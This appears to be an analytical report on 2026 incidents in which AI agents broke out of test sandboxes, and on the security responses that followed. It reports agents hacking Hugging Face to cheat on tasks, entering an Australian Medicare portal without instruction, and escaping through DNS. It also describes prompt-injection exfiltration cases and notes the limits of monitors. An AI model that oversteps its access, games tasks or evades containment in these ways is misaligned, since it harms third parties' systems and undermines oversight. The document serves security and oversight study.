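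Anthropic also recreated the hacking exercise under controlled conditions, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That rate can't be compared directly with the 6 break-ins Anthropic had found in 141,006 ordinary test runs. A break-in required both an open connection and a model that went out through it, which was rare, while the replication measured what the model did in a scenario already known to have gone wrong. The 82% rate doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use either, because the original incidents combined an offensive task, disabled safeguards and a false statement about the internet. Still, the Tech Trenches writer, who says he wanted to see the incidents purely as a containment failure, accepts that the fault in the model's reasoning was reproducible.

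The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* criticises the slogans that the agents "went rogue" and that they "only did what they were rewarded for". Neither fits agents that already knew the answers and attacked Hugging Face to cheat more convincingly. The article attributes the weak containment to commercial pressure, since investors have paid for rapid progress and a laboratory that stops to build a stronger container risks falling behind.

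Critics claim that talk of rogue AI draws attention away from ordinary failures. To support that claim, they would need to show that laboratories neglected their networks because they were preoccupied with misaligned models, when they may just have been in a hurry. Their best evidence is practitioners' complaint that laboratories reject outside advice, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CSO Online, and security executives from both had contributed to the SL5 draft on protecting weights. The critics have a stronger case about public statements. According to Hermes, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in its first announcement, and a reader could easily have missed that OpenAI's own server had provided the way out.

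The two concerns don't have to compete. In March 2025, between jobs at Google and Anthropic, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, which describes the most extreme risks from AI as further along the same spectrum as the ordinary ones. He wanted people worried about either kind of risk to stop fighting each other and persuade everyone else that something could go wrong.

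### Failure by failure

The criticism is easier to judge one failure at a time. For each known failure in the 2026 incidents, the table lists a control that security engineers would have considered standard and what an agent could still have done with that control in place.

| Failure | Standard control | What would have remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server had unknown flaws and a route to the internet | A local copy of the packages, on a server with no outside connection | Attacks on that server and on others inside OpenAI |
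| Agents on separate tasks could write to the same storage | Separate storage and a separate credential for each task | An agent misbehaving alone, or finding a flaw that reconnects it to others |
| OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June | A written rule for stopping a test | Whatever the agents had done in their first month with internet access |
| An OpenAI machine had a known flaw in its Linux kernel | Prompt patching | The break-in at Hugging Face, and a search for unknown kernel flaws |
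| Another OpenAI sandbox approved far too many outside addresses and didn't verify them | Block everything by default, and verify the exceptions from outside the sandbox | Misuse of an approved service |
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses | Answer lookups only for approved names | Messages hidden in whatever traffic is still allowed |
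| Hugging Face's servers held powerful credentials while opening strangers' files | Least privilege | Control of the one machine that opened the file |
| Irregular's test machines had an internet connection by mistake | Block outgoing traffic, and test the block before each batch | Rule-breaking inside the simulated network |
| Companies the models reached had weak passwords or exposed credentials | Stronger logins, and cancelling leaked credentials | An attack on a less careful company |
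| AISI's agents could publish on the open internet | Downloads only, from approved sites | Exploiting a flaw in an approved site |

Half of the rows involve a limit on outgoing traffic, and patching is the only control that requires knowing about a flaw in advance. The criticism of the laboratories' networks is therefore justified. Although OpenAI could not have known about the zero-days, it could have made them much less useful. Alderson notes Anthropic's announcement in August that it was setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests that it hadn't done so before.

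Blocking traffic by default and limiting credentials are among the first things a security engineer would suggest, so the laboratories didn't need foresight to consider them. Still, the right control is easy to pick after the event, and some of these controls have drawbacks. Somebody has to choose and update the packages on a disconnected server, and agents that can't install what they need will do worse on their tests.

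The right-hand column has an entry in every row because none of these controls changes how the model behaves. Even with all ten in place, the model would still have looked for gaps, and OpenAI would have had to rely on there being none.

The alert of 27 June fits the critics' account less well than they think. Alderson writes that the important control worked that day, since the monitoring raised an alert and the responders understood it. He concludes that laboratories may have good security people but not listen when they say to stop. The responders themselves, however, advised letting the test continue. Nobody overruled them, so hiring more people like them or giving them more authority would not have been enough.

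False alarms partly explain why people let problems continue. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed its monitors' correct warnings about some faulty training environments. On Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, a monitor that caught 90% of break-ins and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would catch 5 or 6 break-ins and raise about 1,410 false alarms. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.6% of the time. By contrast, an alarm for outgoing connections from a machine meant to be offline would almost never go off by mistake.

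Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the laboratories tightened security quickly after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. In at least one encouraging case, the French company Mistral mentioned in October that its new model had tried to operate outside its test environment and that it had cut the model off. Hermes says Wallach regards this as an example of what happens when someone is watching.

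Wallach's complaint about slow detection would apply to most companies. Tech Trenches cites IBM's figure of 181 days as the average time to identify a breach in 2025, while OpenAI took 40 days from its agents' first internet access to its first full response. The comparison is too favorable to OpenAI, which had an easier detection task because it owned the agents, the machines and the logs.

### What each side stands to gain

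Many of the critics work for companies that sell security products, and Axios notes a growing market of startups that specialize in securing AI sandboxes. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, collects the views of executives at security companies and their resellers. They told him that businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. This is good advice, but it also encourages businesses to buy the products these executives sell. The executives conceded that the incidents might not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced hacking models.

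A vendor has less reason to dwell on faults in the model, because its products can't fix them. This may be why the strongest version of the claim that there was no alignment failure appears on a vendor's blog. Wallach, Green and Mickens work for research institutions and have no obvious product to sell.

The laboratories may also benefit from stories about powerful models. When the Harvard Gazette asked Mickens whether the disclosures could be a kind of boasting, he said it was certainly possible. He said some cynics in the security community suspect that sandbox escapes had happened before, and that companies publicise them now to prepare for a claim to have built human-level AI. Tech Trenches notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the Hugging Face incident to support an estimate that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.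 According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the heads of three rival AI companies have faced scepticism for suddenly agreeing that development should slow down.

Boasting doesn't explain the disclosures very well. Google didn't disclose its case until a newspaper asked, and Meta's became public through the press. OpenAI could have advertised a dangerous model with less trouble, since its disclosure brought subpoenas from the attorneys general of Alabama and California, and the company says the aftermath delayed its research and tied up its engineers.

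The laboratories' control over the evidence is a more serious problem than their motives. Alderson points out that METR's investigators began with two days at OpenAI and got four more only because the company invited them back. Alderson adds that until the last visit they were working with about 30% of the relevant agent activity. Their agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how well OpenAI carried out its own investigation and repairs. Outsiders could therefore examine why the agents attacked, but both critics and defenders depend on OpenAI's own report for most of what is known about the security failures.

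## How laboratories and researchers responded to the criticism

In May and June 2026, before the criticism, Anthropic and an industry group published advice on containing agents, and their critics would largely have endorsed it. After the summer's disclosures, the laboratories announced further changes, some already made and others promised or proposed.

### What Anthropic had built by May

The risk from an agent depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do, which Anthropic calls the blast radius. Better training reduces the likelihood, but the blast radius grows with every permission the agent gets. If training makes serious mistakes ten times rarer but staff give the agent access to twenty times as much, the expected loss doubles. Anthropic says that by May it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused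 to do a year earlier.

Anthropic first relied on users to supervise its coding tool, Claude Code, which asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can work freely on the project's files but has no network access by default. This cut requests by 84%, and the company published the sandbox's code so that others could inspect it.

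Anthropic is also unusually frank about what went wrong. In a February exercise, a researcher posing as a colleague emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training against planted instructions didn't help, because this instruction came from the user. A limit on outgoing traffic would have blocked the transfer.

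But such a limit failed in Cowork, Anthropic's office assistant. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox allowed that connection. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving everything anyone can do there. For the same reason, approving GitHub would have been a problem for AISI. Anthropic added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

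In that case the weak component was one Anthropic had written itself, while the standard isolation software held up. This supports the critics who wanted the laboratories to use established tools. But the isolation also prevented customers' monitoring software from observing activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but admits that this isn't live monitoring. Tight containment can therefore interfere with close observation, which is a problem for critics who want both.

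### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, published its brief on agents on 3 June. In it, the Forum divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, the owners of the sites agents visit, and users. For example, developers should train models to resist planted instructions, while deployers should provide the sandbox, limit access and watch for odd behaviour.

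The Forum distinguishes fixed controls, such as a blocked network connection, from filters that catch only some attacks, much as Alderson did later. It advises against relying on detection alone and concedes that nobody can review every output when many agents work in parallel.

One of the Forum's suggestions is to remove, in risky uses, at least one part of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can be tricked into leaking the data. The invoicing company's coding agent has all three, since it reads customers' invoices and strangers' issue reports and can post public replies. The company could have the agent draft replies for a programmer to send instead of posting them itself.

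This rule protects the agent's owner but does much less for strangers, because an agent with no private data can still break into someone else's website. The brief concentrates on agents in ordinary use and leaves out malicious people who use agents to attack others. A laboratory's hacking test with the filters off fits neither category, so the tests that caused most of the summer's trouble were largely outside the brief's scope. The brief is also only advice, with no deadlines and no way to check whether members follow it.

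### Promises after the summer

In August, after its own disclosures, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and moved about 150 engineers to alignment and security work. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should make a safety case before training a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Engineers in other industries write them for products such as railway signals.

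Requiring the case before training makes sense because OpenAI's agents first misused the package server during training, months before the July tests. But no finished model exists at that point, so the case would have to rest on the training environment, the monitoring and the rules for stopping. Some claims would be easy to test, such as that no training machine can reach the internet. A claim that training won't reward unauthorised access would be much harder to support, since OpenAI found its own examples of such rewards only when it searched its records after the attack. A case that one company wrote and approved would also do little to answer the complaint that laboratories control the evidence.

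The changes differ in how far they had got when the companies described them, and in how easily an outsider could confirm them.

| Change | Stage | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| No network access by default in Claude Code's sandbox | In use by May | The published code |
| Filter on Cowork's requests to Anthropic's servers | In use by May | Whether an upload with another account's key fails |
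| Live monitoring inside Cowork's virtual machine | Unsolved in May | Whether customers' security software can see the agent |
| Default block on outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters | Under way in August | Whether a connection attempt from inside fails |
| Halt to outside hacking tests, with 150 engineers moved | Announced by Anthropic in August | The conditions under which tests resume |
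| Clearer rules and authority for stopping a test | Promised by OpenAI after the July break-in | A timed drill, from alert to shutdown |
| Safety case before frontier training | Proposed by OpenAI in September | Whether anyone outside the company can reject it |

The number of engineers is the least informative entry, because it measures effort and not results. A timed drill would say much more.

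### An agenda for the field

Researchers had meanwhile tried to work out which security problems deserved attention first. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, was written by people from RAND, Irregular, Redwood Research and several other organisations, who produced its rankings in four steps.

1. Researchers invited 30 senior people to interviews, and five took part. The interviews helped them draw up a list of about 60 possible projects.
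2. Fourteen experts attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas, and after the researchers had merged duplicates, each expert rated the projects for importance.
3. Seven other experts judged how difficult each project would be.
4. The researchers looked up how much work was already under way on each one.

The importance score is the average rating from the workshop. The cost-effectiveness score weighs importance against effort, including money and the difficulty of coordinating people, and accounts for how much others are already doing. The two scores produce lists with quite different projects at the top. Suppose one project rates 9 for importance and 9 for effort, while another rates 6 and 2. The second offers three times as much importance per unit of effort, so a small organisation should probably start there.

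| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | A public library of trusted tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing of threat information and incident reports | Specifications for demanding attack tests |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | Plans for responding to AI incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | A risk-management framework for agents |
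| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host |

Only incident sharing and the risk-management framework made the top ten on both lists. That leaves 18 separate priorities, and specialists wrote a section on each. In retrospect, plans for incident response look like a particularly good choice, given how OpenAI handled the alert in June.

The exact order means little. If 14 people rate a project on a ten-point scale and their ratings typically differ from the average by two points, the average has a standard error of about half a point. Projects a few places apart could easily swap with a different set of guests.

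*AI Security Priorities* also discloses a conflict of interest in detail. Irregular, the contractor behind the misconfigured hacking tests, employs three of the authors and helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The project ranked second for cost-effectiveness, specifications for attack tests, would expand the market for what Irregular sells. RAND told its peer reviewers about the conflict and asked them to look for signs of bias in the method and the recommendations, which is a reasonable safeguard. Most of the list would look sensible whoever had written it, but the conflict is a reason to discount the ranking of the attack-test project somewhat.

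#### The host as the target

The fifth cost-effective project is for security teams to model an AI system as an attacker on the infrastructure that runs it. In the paper's main version, someone or something else directs the attack, perhaps a spy on the staff, a criminal who plants instructions, or another AI system. An agent is useful for this because it is already inside the private network. It may have wide permissions, and its activity there looks normal. It can also choose its next step without contacting whoever directs it, so defenders can't catch it by watching for suspicious outgoing messages.

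*AI Security Priorities* borrows the observation that agents combine the hard parts of insider and outsider threats. Measures against insiders take a lot of labour and suit a small number of trusted people, while measures against outsiders suit large numbers of people with very little access. A company may have thousands of agents with an insider's access, so neither kind of measure fits. Unlike human attackers, however, agents can't plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps them.

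The paper also cites research by Irregular in which agents on harmless tasks exploited flaws and disabled defences after they met obstacles. Nobody had told them to attack anything, though instructions to be creative and finish the task may have contributed. This behaviour is similar to what OpenAI's agents did that summer, and it weakens any threat model that assumes agents attack only when someone tells them to.

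For practical work, the section proposes a catalogue of the ways an agent could attack its host, threat models for different kinds of organisation, staged exercises, and benchmarks. It recommends that machine learning researchers and security practitioners collaborate on this work, because researchers alone may produce a threat model too abstract to act on, and practitioners alone may produce one too narrow to cover what future AI models will do. The invoicing company's two threat models had roughly these faults.

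Another priority, ranked ninth for importance, takes up the old argument about formal proof in a more modest form. It proposes proving properties that people can define exactly, such as that a machine can't upload more than a set amount of data. Such proofs have been expensive because few engineers could write them, but the authors expect AI coding tools to make them much cheaper.

### Reaching security staff in their own terms

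Projects like these need security professionals, most of whom work for ordinary companies with other priorities. Harriet Farlow, a former technical director at Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, has tried to interest them in AI security. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023 to raise awareness of the field. The business struggled at first because she was asking people to care about something they had never heard of, and the only evidence was classified.

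Farlow argues that security staff have little time for misaligned AI, even if they find the arguments convincing, because employers pay them to prevent ransomware, privacy breaches, compliance failures and damage to the company's reputation. Years of exaggerated marketing for AI products have also made many of them sceptical. They rarely encounter alignment research on their field's own blogs or at its conferences, and those who do become interested often can't see a job in alignment that uses their skills.

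She therefore recommends starting from compliance. When a rule requires companies to assess AI risks, they budget for training, and some of the people trained may go on to work on larger dangers. Her own course is marketed to employers on compliance and career prospects, but participants also build and attack a model and learn about alignment. She says they typically finish the course alarmed about AI safety.

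This is one practitioner's experience, and she acknowledges that it may be biased, since she earns money from the course and the people she meets have chosen to take it. Her point about incentives is still persuasive, and elspood made a similar one about company leaders. But a company may do only what the rule requires. Many security departments already exist mainly to satisfy auditors, and a form about AI risk could easily become another document nobody uses.

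Farlow gives alignment researchers most of the responsibility for translation. The practitioners who complained about the laboratories' sandboxes, however, were already interested and thought nobody was listening. By October, events had made persuasion less necessary. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report described "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new threat, alongside criminals and foreign states.

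### The Medicare portal

That warning followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. No one had asked the agent, an internal research model, to hack anything. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, it was looking up how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria.

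Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Without an account or password, it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

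The documents date this to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June. Both can be right, because it was still 18 June in California. The delays below are in Australian time.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | 54 days |
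| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August | 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to the first person who read it | 10 September, 02:42 | 11 September, 14:12 | 35.5 hours |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 September | 19 September | 9 days |

More than half of the three months passed before OpenAI noticed anything. It found the break-in during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The agent's unusual commands evidently raised no effective alarm on either side at the time.

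The 29 days are harder to excuse. A week after Anthropic began reviewing its runs, it published its account of three break-ins, though it had far fewer runs to check. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before OpenAI formally told the government. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that Altman later admitted to "problems with protocols".

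OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report flaws in Services Australia's websites. The email began by describing "a security vulnerability", offered a briefing and ended with "Best". Researchers normally send reports like this when they have noticed a flaw and want the owner to fix it. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own system had been inside the server, which calls for a phone call to whoever handles intrusions. Services Australia treated the email as a flaw report and spent its first working days confirming that the flaw existed.

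The agency could have been quicker too. It read that inbox once a day, and a weekend passed before it began checking. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that auditors had already rated its arrangements for managing incidents only "partly effective". Like the agencies Farlow describes, it has security staff and procedures but no procedure for a message like this one.

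OpenAI has since apologised. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October about new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. The company conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It has disclosed activity involving other Australian services, including that its agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and that a model extracted technical details not meant to be public from a wildfire database.

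### Who has to tell whom

Ordinary breach-notification laws would have done little to speed up OpenAI's email. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach. Australia's scheme allows up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then requires notice as soon as practicable. Both laws concern personal information and put the duty on the organisation that holds it. OpenAI was in the position of the intruder, and as far as anyone knows, no personal information was involved.

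A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. OpenAI's email would have met a 30-day limit by one day. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because both start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, however long it goes without looking for one.

According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents caused by their agents, and acknowledged that disclosure was currently at their own discretion. A common rule would suit them in one respect, because a company that discloses voluntarily would no longer get bad publicity that a competitor could avoid by staying silent.

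On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, but it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as hacking by agents. The government plans a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties, and it is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The duty to report was still only a plan when the documents came out in late November. The reporting deadline was undecided, and the legislation isn't due until 2027.

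Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, but the police said only that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has decided whether a company commits an offence when its software breaks in without instructions, either in the Medicare case or in the Hugging Face case, about which Schneier asked a similar question. Under the proposed offence, a court would instead look at the company's precautions. Blocking outgoing traffic from a test that doesn't need it would very likely count as a reasonable step. But the Medicare agent needed the internet for its research, so its developer would have to show what else it did to keep the agent out of systems that refused it access.

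Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for old incidents, much as blame makes employees report less. OpenAI learned about the Medicare incident only because it searched its records, and a company that feared prosecution might not search. The government expects to give some protection to companies that report promptly, which should help with incidents they already know about. To cover the first 54 days as well, the rules would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems while the agents are running.
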